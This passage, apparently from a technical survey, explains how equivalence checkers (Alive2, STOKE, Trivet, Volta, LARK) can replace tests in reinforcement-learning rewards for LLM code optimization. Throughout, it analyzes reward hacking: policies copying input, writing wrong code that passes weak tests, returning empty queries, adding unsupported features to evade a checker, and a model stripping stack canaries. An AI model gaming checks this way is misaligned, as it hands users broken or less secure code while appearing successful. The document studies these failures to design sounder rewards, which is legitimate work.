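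Finally, the check covers only one iteration of the vectorized loop. Another of the 149 loops multiplies the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. A correct vectorized version starts with the even factors from 2 to 16 and adds 16 to each after every block of eight elements. The check would also accept a version that omitted this addition, which would be right for the first block and wrong for every later one. Any test with a longer array would expose the error, so a bounded proof works best alongside tests, including in LLM-VeriOpt, a training project that uses Alive2's verdicts in its reward.

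### Running both programs in step

A proof that covers any number of loop iterations needs induction. Necula's validator does this induction with a *simulation relation*, which pairs points in the two programs and lists equations between their variables that must hold whenever both programs reach those points.

In Necula's example, the reference program sets a[i] to g * i + 3 for every i from 0 to n − 1. The optimized version avoids the multiplication. It keeps a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g in each iteration, and writes r into the array. The equation that links the two loops is

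g × i + 3 = r

The condition r = g × i + 3 holds at the start, when i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds before an iteration, both programs write the same number in that iteration. It still holds afterwards, because the candidate's next value, r + g, equals the reference's, g × (i + 1) + 3. The programs therefore agree for every n. A condition like this, which every iteration preserves, is called an invariant. The solver only has to check one iteration at a time, so it doesn't need to unroll the loop.

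The proof assumes that writing to the array never changes g. Necula points out that this could be false, because nothing stops i from running past the end of the array into the memory that holds g. C compilers make the same assumption.

A related method combines the two programs into a single *product program* and proves that their results match when it ends. If the product runs the first program to the end before starting the second, the solver needs a complete description of what each loop computes, but if it alternates between them, a relation between their states at each step is enough.

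Matching up the two programs' steps can be difficult. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two functions that flip the bits of every number in an array. One handles a single number at a time, while the other handles two at a time, after handling the first number separately if the array's length is odd. For an array of four numbers, the first function's loop runs four times and the second's runs twice. For five numbers, the first runs five times and the second still runs twice. Earlier automatic tools failed on this pair because they needed a fixed ratio between the number of times each loop runs.

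Churchill and colleagues find the match by running both functions on test inputs and recording their states. Their tool guesses a condition for pairing the states, in this case that both functions have reached the same place in the array. From the paired states it learns possible invariants, such as that both functions have the same number of elements left and identical memories. An SMT solver then tries to prove that every paired step preserves the invariants and that the two functions can't take any other combination of paths.

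The tests in this method only supply guesses. If a guess is wrong, the proof fails and the tool tries another guess or reports that the result is inconclusive. A gap in the tests can therefore prevent a proof but can't lead to a wrong one. The tool worked directly on machine-level code and proved the correctness of 56 loops that GCC and the Clang compiler had vectorized, as well as a hand-optimized string-length function from the GNU C library.

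### Invariants from language models

Finding a good invariant is usually the hardest part, and no algorithm can do it for every program. A language model can suggest one. In *Quokka* (2025), which concerns proofs about single programs, the model names a place in the code and a condition that should hold there. A verifier then checks that the condition is true and that it helps prove the goal.

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested whether models can do this for pairs of programs. One pair computes a row of pixels in an image of the Mandelbrot set. The original resets the variables x and y at the end of each pixel, and the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that x and y agree whenever both programs return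 to the top of the outer loop. In one small run, x is 0 at that point in the original and 5 in the optimized version. The programs are still equivalent because the optimized version resets x before using it. When the model had to write its argument in a format that software could check, it found a correct invariant, with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

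The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs that five models wrote without feedback for 200 equivalent pairs. This rose to 80% when the models could see which steps had failed and try again. The models were less reliable as judges of their own work, accepting 27 of 411 claims that a solver had refuted. In a reward, a language model is therefore better used to suggest proofs than to decide whether they are right.

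### Rewrites with nothing to match up

These methods work best when the candidate performs roughly the same operations as the reference in roughly the same order. Even swapping two nested loops makes them harder to apply, because the two programs then visit the same elements in different orders. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* uses simulation relations for optimizations that keep the program's structure and special rules for those that change it.

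Replacing one sorting algorithm with another is even harder to validate. Insertion sort keeps a sorted section at the front of the list and adds one element to it at a time. Merge sort builds many short sorted sections and joins them. Halfway through, the two lists can be in very different orders, with no simple equation connecting them. They match only at the end, when both hold the same elements in sorted order. Proving that they match requires a separate proof that each algorithm sorts correctly, which is much more work than comparing two similar loops step by step. This is a serious limit for code optimization, since a better algorithm often gives the largest speedup.

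*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) gives each library function a specification that describes what it does to abstract data such as a list. If both programs call a library's sort function, the proof can treat the call as one step that turns a list into a sorted list. But if the reference program contains its own sorting code, somebody still has to prove that this code sorts.

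### Proofs written by language models

Such a proof can be written in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq in which a small core, the kernel, checks every step. Writing the proofs by hand takes expertise, but language models can now do much of the work. This returns to the two-part design of Pnueli and colleagues, with the model as the analyzer and the kernel as the proof checker.

Kim and colleagues used this approach to check 519 C programs that a language model had translated into Rust. They compiled both versions to LLVM IR, and AI agents wrote refinement proofs in Rocq. They proved 486 translations (94%) correct without bounding loops and found three that were wrong. Each check took 23.3 minutes on average. The task was translation rather than optimization, but the translations often restructured the code, as an optimizing policy might.

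Liao and colleagues' tool Trivet, from September 2026, checks whether optimizations are correct. It first generates the outline of a Lean proof without using a language model. The outline lists every way the reference could produce poison or undefined behaviour and handles most of these cases automatically. GPT-5.5 then tries to prove the remaining parts, which are that the two results are equal and that the candidate adds no undefined behaviour. It uses Lean's error messages to correct mistakes. In parallel, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. Trivet rejects any proof that changes either function or the statement to be proved, leaves a step unfinished or adds assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones.

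The researchers tested it on 148 LLVM optimizations, half of them correct and half incorrect:

| Optimizations | Number | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fixed integer size | 30 | 30 proved | 20 proved |
| Correct, any integer size | 30 | 30 proved | Not supported |
| Incorrect, fixed integer size | 30 | 30 refuted | 29 refuted |
| Incorrect, any integer size | 30 | 30 refuted | Not supported |
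| Correct, with a loop | 14 | 14 proved | Not compared |
| Incorrect, with a loop | 14 | 13 refuted | Not compared |

Alive2's 20 out of 30 isn't its usual success rate, because the researchers chose half of the fixed-size cases for being ones Alive2 could not solve in 10 seconds. Alive2 solved each of the 15 easier correct cases in less than a second, while Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes. Of the 15 harder cases, Alive2 finished five within two hours, and Trivet proved all 15 in at most 21 minutes each. It would therefore make sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the cases Alive2 doesn't solve.

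Trivet's loop proofs use induction, so they hold for any number of iterations. One of the optimizations concerns a function that divides n by a, then divides the result by b through repeated subtraction. The faster version returns n / (a × b) directly. If x is what is left to divide and q counts the subtractions so far, the invariant is

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts at x = 33. After five subtractions x is 13 and q is 5, and 5 + ⌊13 / 4⌋ is 8, the same as ⌊100 / 12⌋. This replaces a whole loop with one division, which is a much bigger change than most of those above. A bounded check would cover only inputs that need a few subtractions.

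In the one case Trivet failed to settle, the rewrite computes x * n instead of adding x to a total n times in a loop. The rewrite is incorrect because when x is poison and n is 0, the loop never runs and the original returns 0, while the product is poison. The model did not find this counterexample in its five attempts.

Trivet currently handles only integer arithmetic, so it can't check code that accesses memory or uses floating-point numbers. The only loops it supports are simple ones that the optimization removes entirely, so it could not check most of the vectorized loops in *LLM-Vectorizer*, let alone a GPU kernel.

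## Putting an equivalence checker into the reward

A checker that can decide most candidates can replace the tests in the reward. The formula is still r = c × f(s), but c is now 1 only if the checker proves that the candidate refines the reference program. The argument that this keeps a policy from profiting from wrong code has three premises:

1. A rejected candidate scores zero, and an accepted one scores zero or more.
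2. The checker is sound, so it accepts only candidates that refine the reference program under its model of how programs behave.
3. Training makes a candidate more likely only if it scores above the average of its group.

Rejected candidates receive zero reward and no reward is negative, so a rejected candidate can never score above its group's average. Training therefore reinforces only candidates that refine the reference program, according to the checker's model.

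In the earlier example of a group of four, one candidate skipped some untested work and ran ten times as fast as the reference. When tests determined the reward, that candidate raised the group's mean to 2.8, so training discouraged the one correct candidate, which scored 1.2. With a checker in place of the tests, the exploit scores zero, the mean falls to 0.3, and only the correct candidate scores above the mean.

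The policy can still write wrong programs when an equivalence checker is part of the reward. Reinforcing a correct rewrite can also make similar but wrong rewrites more likely. Those score zero when they occur in training, which discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the trained model's programs will be correct. Anyone who uses the model still has to run the checker on its output and keep the original program when the check fails.

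The premises allow the checker's model to differ from the real machine, for instance by ignoring later loop iterations. They also don't constrain f(s), so a policy can still look for correct programs that only appear fast. Real checkers often return neither yes nor no, and a designer who rewards undecided candidates gives up the first premise.

### STOKE: tests first, then a proof

People used checkers when searching for faster code well before language models could write code. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) described STOKE, which makes random changes to short pieces of machine code, such as replacing an instruction or one of its operands, or swapping two instructions. STOKE scores each version by adding a penalty for wrong results to an estimate of running time, so lower scores are better. It keeps every change that lowers the score and some that raise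 it. With the published settings, a change that raises the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being kept, so the search can pass through worse programs on the way to better ones.

Ideally, an SMT-based validator would check every version, but it could do fewer than 100 checks per second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second. STOKE therefore runs the tests first, 32 by default, and uses the validator only when a version passes them all. If the validator finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests, so later versions with the same mistake fail quickly. Schkufza and colleagues found that a few failed validations were enough to make the tests a good predictor of whether a version would pass validation.

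A reward can also run tests before the equivalence checker. Tests with correct expected outputs reject only wrong candidates, so this order saves time without weakening the proof.

When a version fails a test, STOKE counts the wrong output bits to measure whether the search is getting closer. This partial credit can be misleading. For example, one function in the paper rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test and receives a very low penalty. This can leave the search stuck, but STOKE can't return a wrong program because the final program has to pass validation. In reinforcement learning, however, partial credit changes the policy itself.

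STOKE estimates a program's speed by adding up the typical latencies of its instructions. At the end of the search, it measures the actual running times of all versions whose cost is within 20% of the best and returns the fastest. On a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL, STOKE's version was 1.6 times as fast as the output of the GCC compiler at full optimization. GCC's code did four multiplications, and STOKE found a single hardware instruction that could do all four.

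The validator makes two simplifying assumptions. First, it treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. This is safe because a proof that holds for every such function also holds for multiplication, but the validator can no longer prove that x × 2 equals x + x. Second, it assumes that code accesses the stack, which holds a function's local data, only at fixed offsets from the stack pointer. If a program accesses the stack some other way, the validator could accept a wrong rewrite.

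STOKE also handles only code without loops. *SuperCoder*, by Wei and colleagues, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,872 assembly programs averaging 130 lines, including programs with loops. Existing equivalence checkers for assembly could not handle such complex control flow, so the paper used tests instead of a proof. The reward was the speedup if the model's program passed every test, and zero otherwise. The share of programs that passed rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup over GCC's optimized code rose from 1.10 to 1.46.

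The number of those programs that are equivalent to the original is unknown. The test suites for the evaluation programs execute 96.2% of the lines but have only about nine tests per program. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, nine random tests would miss the error 91% of the time.

In the same paper, Wei and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4 without further training. It removed the *stack canary* in roughly a quarter of its rewrites that passed the tests. A stack canary is a value that a compiler places next to a function's local data, and the program checks it before the function returns to detect attacks that write past the end of a buffer. Removing it saves a few instructions and doesn't change the result of an ordinary test.

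Whether an equivalence checker would reject the removal depends on the reference program. If the reference is the C source, the removal counts as a refinement, because writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behaviour in C and a candidate may do anything afterwards. GCC's assembly code has defined behaviour when the buffer overflows, so if that code is the reference and the checker models it fully, an input that overflows the buffer is a counterexample.

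### Training against Alive2

In *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026), Fang, Kang and colleagues included the result from Alive2, the SMT-based checker for LLVM, in a GRPO reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to rewrite one LLVM function at a time, aiming to match or beat *instcombine*, a handwritten LLVM pass that replaces short sequences of instructions with more efficient ones.

The functions came from the test suites of LLVM and GCC. Fang and colleagues compiled each one without optimization, ran instcombine on it, and kept the pair if Alive2 could prove the two versions equivalent and neither was too long. This left 34,190 pairs for training. They built a separate test set of 4,386 functions the same way. The filter removes functions on which Alive2 times out, so the results apply to code that Alive2 can check within its time limit.

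Before training, the policy's verification rate overstated its ability to optimize code. Alive2 verified 73.2% of its answers, but more than three quarters of those were copies of the input. Only 16.4% of all answers were both verified and different from the input, and only 1.2% improved the estimated speed. Copying was never the best answer, because instcombine changed every function in the test set.

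An unchanged copy of the program is the safest answer under any equivalence check, and real changes rarely succeeded at first, so training had little to reinforce. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Chambon and colleagues saw this in around 40 to 50% of groups early in training when they used yes-or-no rewards for speed. A 5% success rate would be enough to explain it, since 16 independent rollouts would then all fail 44% of the time. At 1%, they would all fail 85% of the time. A checker makes rewards sparser than tests do, because it rejects both wrong candidates that would pass the tests and correct ones that it can't prove equivalent.

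Fang and colleagues got around this by training four models in turn:

1. Model Zero came from running GRPO directly on the original model, which often collapses because so few attempts succeed. Alive2 verified only 50.1% of its answers. Its main use was as a source of typical mistakes, which the researchers saved together with Alive2's error messages.
2. The Warm-up Model learned by imitation. Some of its examples gave the right answer immediately. Others contained one of Model Zero's mistakes, Alive2's error message and then the right answer, taken from instcombine.
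3. Model-Correctness continued from there with GRPO and a reward for correct code. It also earned a reward for predicting Alive2's verdict on its own first attempt.
4. Model-Latency continued with a reward for speed, which no longer depended on similarity to instcombine's output.

### The reward for correctness

The reward for an answer in the correctness stage was

r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

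Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the input, and m is 1 if it is identical to instcombine's version. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term, b, is a BLEU score, which measures how similar the text is to instcombine's version on a scale from 0 to 1. The possible rewards are:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | b, so at most 1 |
| Right format, not proved equivalent | 1 + b, so less than 2 |
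| Proved equivalent, differs from instcombine's version | 2 + b, so at least 2 |
| Identical to instcombine's version | 4 |

The second row stays below 2 because b reaches 1 only when the answer exactly matches instcombine's version, which Alive2 had already proved equivalent for every training function. So among answers in the right format, any proved answer outscores any unproved one.

That ranking is weaker than the gate in the three premises, because wrong code still gets some reward. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and score 1.9, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3. The mean is 1.55, so the first answer gets an advantage of about 1.5 and training makes it more likely. Fang and colleagues accepted this so that the policy could still learn when no answer is correct. STOKE also gives partial credit for closeness, but here the credit measures closeness to the text of a known solution, and a wrong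 program can differ from that text by a single character.

The reward also leaves copying attractive. Suppose a copy of the input has a BLEU score of 0.5 and so earns 2.5, while a failed attempt at a real optimization earns 1.8 and a perfect attempt earns 4. Attempting the optimization earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about a third of the time. The Warm-up Model helps because it raises the success rate before this reward applies.

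In theory, the policy could also exploit the extra reward for predicting Alive2's verdict. It earned 1 for correctly predicting success and between 0.5 and 1 for correctly predicting failure, depending on how closely it reproduced the error message. It could therefore write a deliberate error with a predictable message, then give the right answer, and earn as much as for being right the first time. Fang and colleagues noticed this possibility but found that the policy moved towards correct first attempts, since the message is difficult to reproduce.

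### The reward for speed

In the last stage, u is the estimated latency of the unoptimized function divided by that of the candidate. The reward is zero if Alive2 doesn't prove the candidate equivalent or if u is 1 or less. Otherwise it is

r = min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ

where U is a cap and γ is greater than 1, which favours larger speedups. Fang and colleagues set U so that 80% of instcombine's own speedups on the training functions were below it. Taking U = 3 and γ = 2 as an example gives these rewards:

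| Candidate | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ten times as fast, but wrong | 0 |
| Copy of the input | 0 |
| Correct, 1.5 times as fast | 0.06 |
| Correct, 2 times as fast | 0.25 |
| Correct, 3 or more times as fast | 1 |

This reward meets the first premise and also removes the reason to copy the reference program. Under *SuperCoder*'s reward, a copy scores about 1, not far below the trained model's average speedup of 1.46.

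A wrong rewrite now costs no more than a copy, so the policy loses nothing by trying changes it will probably get wrong. That could have led to many more errors, but the share of wrong answers hardly moved between the last two models:

| Alive2's verdict on the test functions | Original model | Model-Correctness | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Copies of the input (included above) | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
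| Not equivalent | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The share of answers that were not equivalent rose slightly during training, from 4.2% to 5.4%, because the final model changes almost every function. Among answers that changed the code and that Alive2 could prove equivalent or not equivalent, the error rate fell from 20% to 6%. Even 6% is far too high for a compiler, so Fang and colleagues use the unoptimized function whenever Alive2 does not verify the answer.

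With that fallback, the final model's code was on average 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. The model beat instcombine on 20.1% of functions and lost on 22.6%. Taking the better of the two results for each function gave a 17% improvement over instcombine alone. One function stored two zeros in memory and read them back as a single number. The model reduced it to returning 0, while instcombine kept the memory operations. Since the model had seen only instcombine's solutions as examples, its improvements on them probably came from reinforcement learning.

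### What the speed figure measures

Fang and colleagues estimated all these speedups by adding up the latency that LLVM assigns to each instruction for a type of ARM processor. They never timed the programs, so the reward has no noise and a policy has no timer to tamper with. None of the stream or clock exploits from GPU training could therefore work here.

A policy could exploit the latency estimate instead. The sum counts each instruction once, however many times it runs. Unrolling a loop, which often makes code faster, therefore looks like a slowdown, and rolling repeated instructions into a loop looks like a speedup. The sum also ignores that processors can execute several instructions at once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order, but those additions take seven steps if each has to wait for the one before it, and only three if the numbers are added in pairs. Both versions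 have the same estimated latency. With integers that wrap around, they are also equivalent, so Alive2 would accept either one.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would fail for changes such as loop unrolling, but argue that it is good enough for the small local changes they studied. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes a more accurate alternative, LLVM's machine-code analyser llvm-mca, which estimates the number of cycles on a specific processor. Timing the best few candidates at the end, as STOKE does, would also expose a fake speedup, but by then the wrong estimate would already have guided the search or training.

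The correctness figures depend on a model too. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because of its limited handling of loops. They say there were so few because instcombine doesn't transform loops in complex ways and the reward doesn't encourage the policy to do so. A policy trained to optimize loops would have much more to gain from such errors. The errors would also be harder to notice because Alive2 supplies both the training reward and the final score, so the rate of proved answers would rise as the policy learned to fool it.

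### When the checker can't decide

LLM-VeriOpt treats an inconclusive verdict like a refutation, so an undecided candidate earns nothing for speed. This withholds reward from few correct answers when only 1.5% of answers are undecided, but could withhold it from many on other code. Alive2 left about 80% of the function pairs from SQLite undecided. A policy trained on that code would earn zero for most correct rewrites. It would also learn to favor rewrites that Alive2 can prove correct, and to avoid unsupported features even where they make code faster.

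Projects that work with SQL, the standard language for database queries, have tried more generous rules. Running two queries on one database and comparing the results tests equivalence but does not prove it, because equivalent queries must agree on every possible database.

*E3-Rewrite* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to rewrite queries so that they run faster. A formal checker called QED-Solver first tries to determine whether the original and rewritten queries are equivalent. If it can't decide, a language model judges them, and if that is inconclusive too, the system runs both queries on sample databases. A candidate can therefore get full credit for equivalence without a proof. Wang, Miltner and Chen found that language models make mistakes when judging equivalence. Training would also favour wrong queries that QED-Solver can't analyse and the language model accepts.

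*E3-Rewrite* leaves a second gap in how it combines the scores. The total reward is a weighted sum of three scores, for equivalence, for running without an error, and for reducing the database's own estimate of the query's cost. A query can earn the third score even if it isn't equivalent to the original. With equal weights of 1, a query that always returns an empty table and has almost no estimated cost scores 0 for equivalence, 1 for running and nearly 1 for speed, or almost 2 in total. A correct rewrite that cuts the estimated cost by 30% scores 2.3. If speed counted double, the empty query would get almost 3 and the correct one 2.6. Even with weights that always rank correct queries first, a group without any correct query would reinforce the wrong one with the lowest estimated cost. Chambon and colleagues found the same weakness when they added a speed score to a correctness score.

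Xu and colleagues reduced the risk by training in two stages. The first rewarded queries that ran and were equivalent to the original, and the second also rewarded speed. A copy of the original query receives the maximum reward in the first stage, so that stage gives the model no incentive to change the query. On the TPC-H benchmark of business queries, the final system cut the average running time from 78.8 to 29.7 seconds, and 99.6% of its rewrites were equivalent, compared with 90.1% for the same system without reinforcement learning. The running times were measured, which makes them better evidence than the estimates used in training. But rewrites counted as equivalent if they gave the same output as the original on one database, which doesn't prove that they would do so on every database.

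*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) shows how often such a test can mislead. The paper's system, ReViSQL, turns questions in ordinary language into SQL. The task does not involve making queries faster, but each training question comes with a correct reference query. The usual reward is 1 if the policy's query gives the same result as the reference on an example database. During a pilot run of 300 training steps, the researchers also passed the rewarded queries to an equivalence checker, VeriEQL. It showed that, on average, 32.8% of them were not equivalent to the reference, and this share did not fall as the policy improved.

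One of the refuted queries was supposed to compute a customer's average order total, but it averaged the prices of individual items instead. The two averages were equal for that customer because every order contained exactly one item. Zhu and Choi also revised questions whose correct answer was an empty table so that the answer contained some data, because a query that always returns nothing would have earned full reward on the originals.

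VeriEQL checks only databases with up to two rows per table, which limits its proofs more than its refutations. A query for the two most expensive products and a query for the three most expensive agree on every table that small, so the checker can't distinguish them, but a difference that appears with two rows is real. The true share of wrong queries could therefore be higher than 32.8%. It could also be lower, because VeriEQL converts every column to either whole numbers or text, and some of its counterexamples may not be possible in the real database. Comparing results on a single database is a weak test, so the figure doesn't apply directly to projects with better test suites.

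The final version of ReViSQL made only limited use of these verdicts. A query with the wrong result on the example database scores 0. A query with the right result scores 0.8 if VeriEQL refutes its equivalence. It scores 1 if VeriEQL proves equivalence, runs out of time or doesn't support the query. The researchers chose a small penalty because they did not fully trust the checker.

GRPO reinforces a refuted query that scores 0.8 if the group's mean score is lower, and discourages it if the mean is higher. In a group of 16 with eight wrong results, four refuted queries and four accepted ones, the mean is 0.45, so training reinforces the refuted queries. In a group with four refuted queries and 12 accepted ones, the mean is 0.95, so training discourages them. The penalty therefore discourages refuted queries on questions the policy can already answer, but not on those it is still learning.

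A wrong query can also escape the penalty by using a feature that VeriEQL doesn't support, such as a window function. If a query passes the test but VeriEQL refutes it, adding an unsupported feature raises its reward from 0.8 to 1. If the policy occasionally writes such queries, training will reinforce them, even without giving the policy any information about VeriEQL.

ReViSQL's reward changes improved accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points on two benchmarks with expert-corrected answers. But the changes included penalties for ignoring background information about the database, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of these penalties from that of the other changes.

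| System | Reward if refuted | Reward if undecided | Can wrong code earn reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-VeriOpt, speed stage (Fang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | Only if Alive2 wrongly accepts it |
| E3-Rewrite (Xu and colleagues) | Credit for running and for speed | Depends on a language model, then on test runs | Yes |
| ReViSQL (Zhu and Choi) | 0.8 if it passes the test | 1 if it passes the test | Yes |

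The more often a checker is undecided, the more the rule for those cases matters. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, 125 vectorized loops passed the tests. A rule that gave full reward unless Alive2 refuted a candidate would have accepted 88 of them, including 31 without a proof. A rule that required a proof would have accepted 57 and rejected an unknown number of correct loops.

A third possibility is to leave undecided candidates out of the group when computing advantages, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages them. A wrong program that is too hard to analyse would then avoid a penalty but gain nothing.

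## Equivalence checking for GPU kernels

Alive2 and similar validators follow a single thread of execution, but most of the documented exploits come from GPU kernels, which run thousands of threads at once. A checker for kernels has to cover every order in which those threads might run.

### Races and barriers

A GPU kernel runs as a grid of thread blocks. A block usually has 128 to 1,024 threads, which the hardware groups into *warps* of 32. Threads in a block exchange data through a small, fast *shared memory*. The order in which they run isn't fixed, so a thread that needs another thread's result has to wait at a barrier, an instruction that no thread can pass until every thread in the block has reached it.

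Without the barrier, the kernel has a *data race*, meaning that two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The result can depend on timing. Tests often miss this because a particular GPU may run the threads in the same harmless order almost every time. Trying every order is impractical, because even two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 possible interleavings.

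Waiting at a barrier takes time, so a speed reward encourages a policy to delete it, just as it encourages deleting bounds checks.

Races are common in kernels that have passed tests. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer that KernelBench's tests had marked correct. They found errors in 600 of them (8.6%), and then ran NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which monitors a kernel's memory accesses as it runs, on the same 600:

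| Type of error | Kernels | Flagged by Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong synchronization | 220 | 220 |
| Wrong exchange of values within a warp | 73 | 14 |
| Invalid or uninitialized memory access | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |

Compute Sanitizer flagged all 220 synchronization errors, including 131 races between warps in shared memory, so a harness could have caught them without any proof. The tool does much worse on wrong computations, which it isn't designed to find. It also checks only the inputs it runs, so it can miss a race that occurs only at an unusual input size.

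Parallelism causes another problem for methods that run two programs in step, which need matching points in both programs. An optimized kernel often divides the work among its threads very differently from the reference. A simple reference for attention, the central operation in large language models, may use one thread where the fast version uses 128, so no thread in one kernel corresponds to a thread in the other.

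### Volta: one schedule that stands for all

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a checker that avoids matching threads by comparing only the kernels' final results. Volta runs each kernel with symbols in place of the input numbers, which gives a formula for every output, and then decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. It reads PTX, the assembly language that NVIDIA's compiler generates from CUDA, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the kernel.

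Their example is softmax, a step in attention that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With four inputs, output i is

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃))

The reference kernel has four threads. Thread i computes e^(xᵢ), stores it in slot i of a shared array and waits at a barrier. After the barrier, each thread adds up all four slots and divides its own value by the sum.

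Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches the barrier, then does the same for threads 1, 2 and 3. Once all four have arrived, it lets them continue, again one at a time. For each memory location, it records which threads have read or written it since they last synchronized. If the barrier were missing, thread 0 would read slot 1 and run to the end. Thread 1 would then write to slot 1 with no barrier in between, and Volta would report a race. If every thread is waiting and none can continue, Volta reports a deadlock.

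This covers only one of the many possible schedules. To extend the result to the others, Driscoll and colleagues proved a *confluence* theorem and checked it in the proof assistant Agda. By this theorem, two partial runs of the same kernel can always continue to a common state, even if they have scheduled the threads differently. So if one schedule finishes without a race or deadlock, every schedule produces the same result. This holds because threads without races never interfere with each other between barriers, so swapping their steps doesn't change the result. Driscoll and colleagues also proved that Volta finds every race and reports only races that can occur.

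The theorem requires that branches and memory addresses don't depend on the input data. Otherwise, some inputs could make a thread skip a barrier or write to a different location than it did in the symbolic run.

### Comparing the formulas

The candidate in this example is the softmax from FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. Each thread reads the four inputs one by one and keeps the largest value so far, along with a running sum that it rescales whenever the largest value changes. The candidate uses no shared memory or barriers.

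Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the largest of the first two, three and four inputs. Volta's formula for the candidate's first output is e^(x₀ − M₃) / D, where

D = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁)) × e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂)) × e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃)

Multiplying this out cancels M₁ and M₂, so D equals e^(−M₃) times the sum in the reference kernel. The numerator contains the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the two outputs are equal.

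To decide whether two formulas are equal for all inputs, Volta rewrites their difference as a sum of terms p × e^h, where p and h are polynomials in the inputs, and merges terms whose exponents differ only by a constant. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. With a single variable, the term with the fastest-growing exponent would eventually outweigh all the others if its p were not zero, so its p must be zero. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining terms. Volta therefore only has to compare coefficients.

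The proof doesn't cover maxima or exponentials inside exponentials. Volta simplifies these with extra rules, which were enough for the kernels in the paper. On the FlashAttention kernels, the general-purpose solver Z3 stopped without an answer after about five minutes on a single output, even with the rule e^x × e^y = e^(x + y) added. Volta took about 6.5 seconds to check one output on its own. When it checked all the outputs, the median time fell to 0.09 seconds per output because it reuses earlier work.

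### What Volta covers

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on matrix multiplication, convolution, attention and sums of many numbers, and every check took less than three minutes. Volta proved the equivalence of three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code. It did the same for a convolution kernel that language models had optimized to run 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known tutorial on fast summation in CUDA. Those three omit barriers within a warp because the threads of a warp used to run in lockstep automatically. NVIDIA later removed that behaviour, so the kernels now contain races. A test on an old GPU would not have revealed them.

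Volta can check a kernel only if the tensor sizes and the numbers of blocks and threads are fixed, and every branch and memory address depends only on those numbers and the thread's position. It verifies these conditions and rejects any kernel that breaks them. Most machine-learning kernels meet them, but kernels that sort or select values do not. Volta would probably reject the kernel by Luo and colleagues that picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, so it couldn't determine whether that kernel's 1,101-fold speedup was genuine. A proof also holds only for the sizes Volta checked.

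Volta compares kernels block by block, so the two kernels must launch the same number of blocks. The experiments compared only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behaved alike. A kernel that did its work in the first block and skipped it in all the others would have passed. Checking every block is possible but slow. One of the matrix multiplications uses 4,096 blocks, and at just over two minutes per block, a full check would take about six days on a single processor core.

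Volta's reference program must be a GPU kernel, but training tasks usually supply a PyTorch program. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that, even if Volta could read individual PyTorch operations, it would apply to only about 242 of Sakana's 6,988 kernels, because the others don't replace the operations one by one.

### LARK: agents write the proof and Lean checks it

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) compares a kernel directly with its PyTorch reference. It uses language-model agents to write proofs in Lean, much as Trivet does for LLVM code.

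Before checking any kernels, Zhang and colleagues wrote a model of the GPU in Lean that defines every supported instruction. They tested each definition against a real GPU on random inputs and found a mistake in one, which computed e^x where the hardware computes 2^x.

When a kernel arrives, a fixed program translates it into Lean, converts the translation back to text and checks that the text matches the original byte for byte. Fixed definitions also determine the theorem to be proved, so an agent can't substitute an easier one. The proof has three parts:

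1. **No races.** Between two barriers, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. The rest of the proof can then treat the threads as running one after another.
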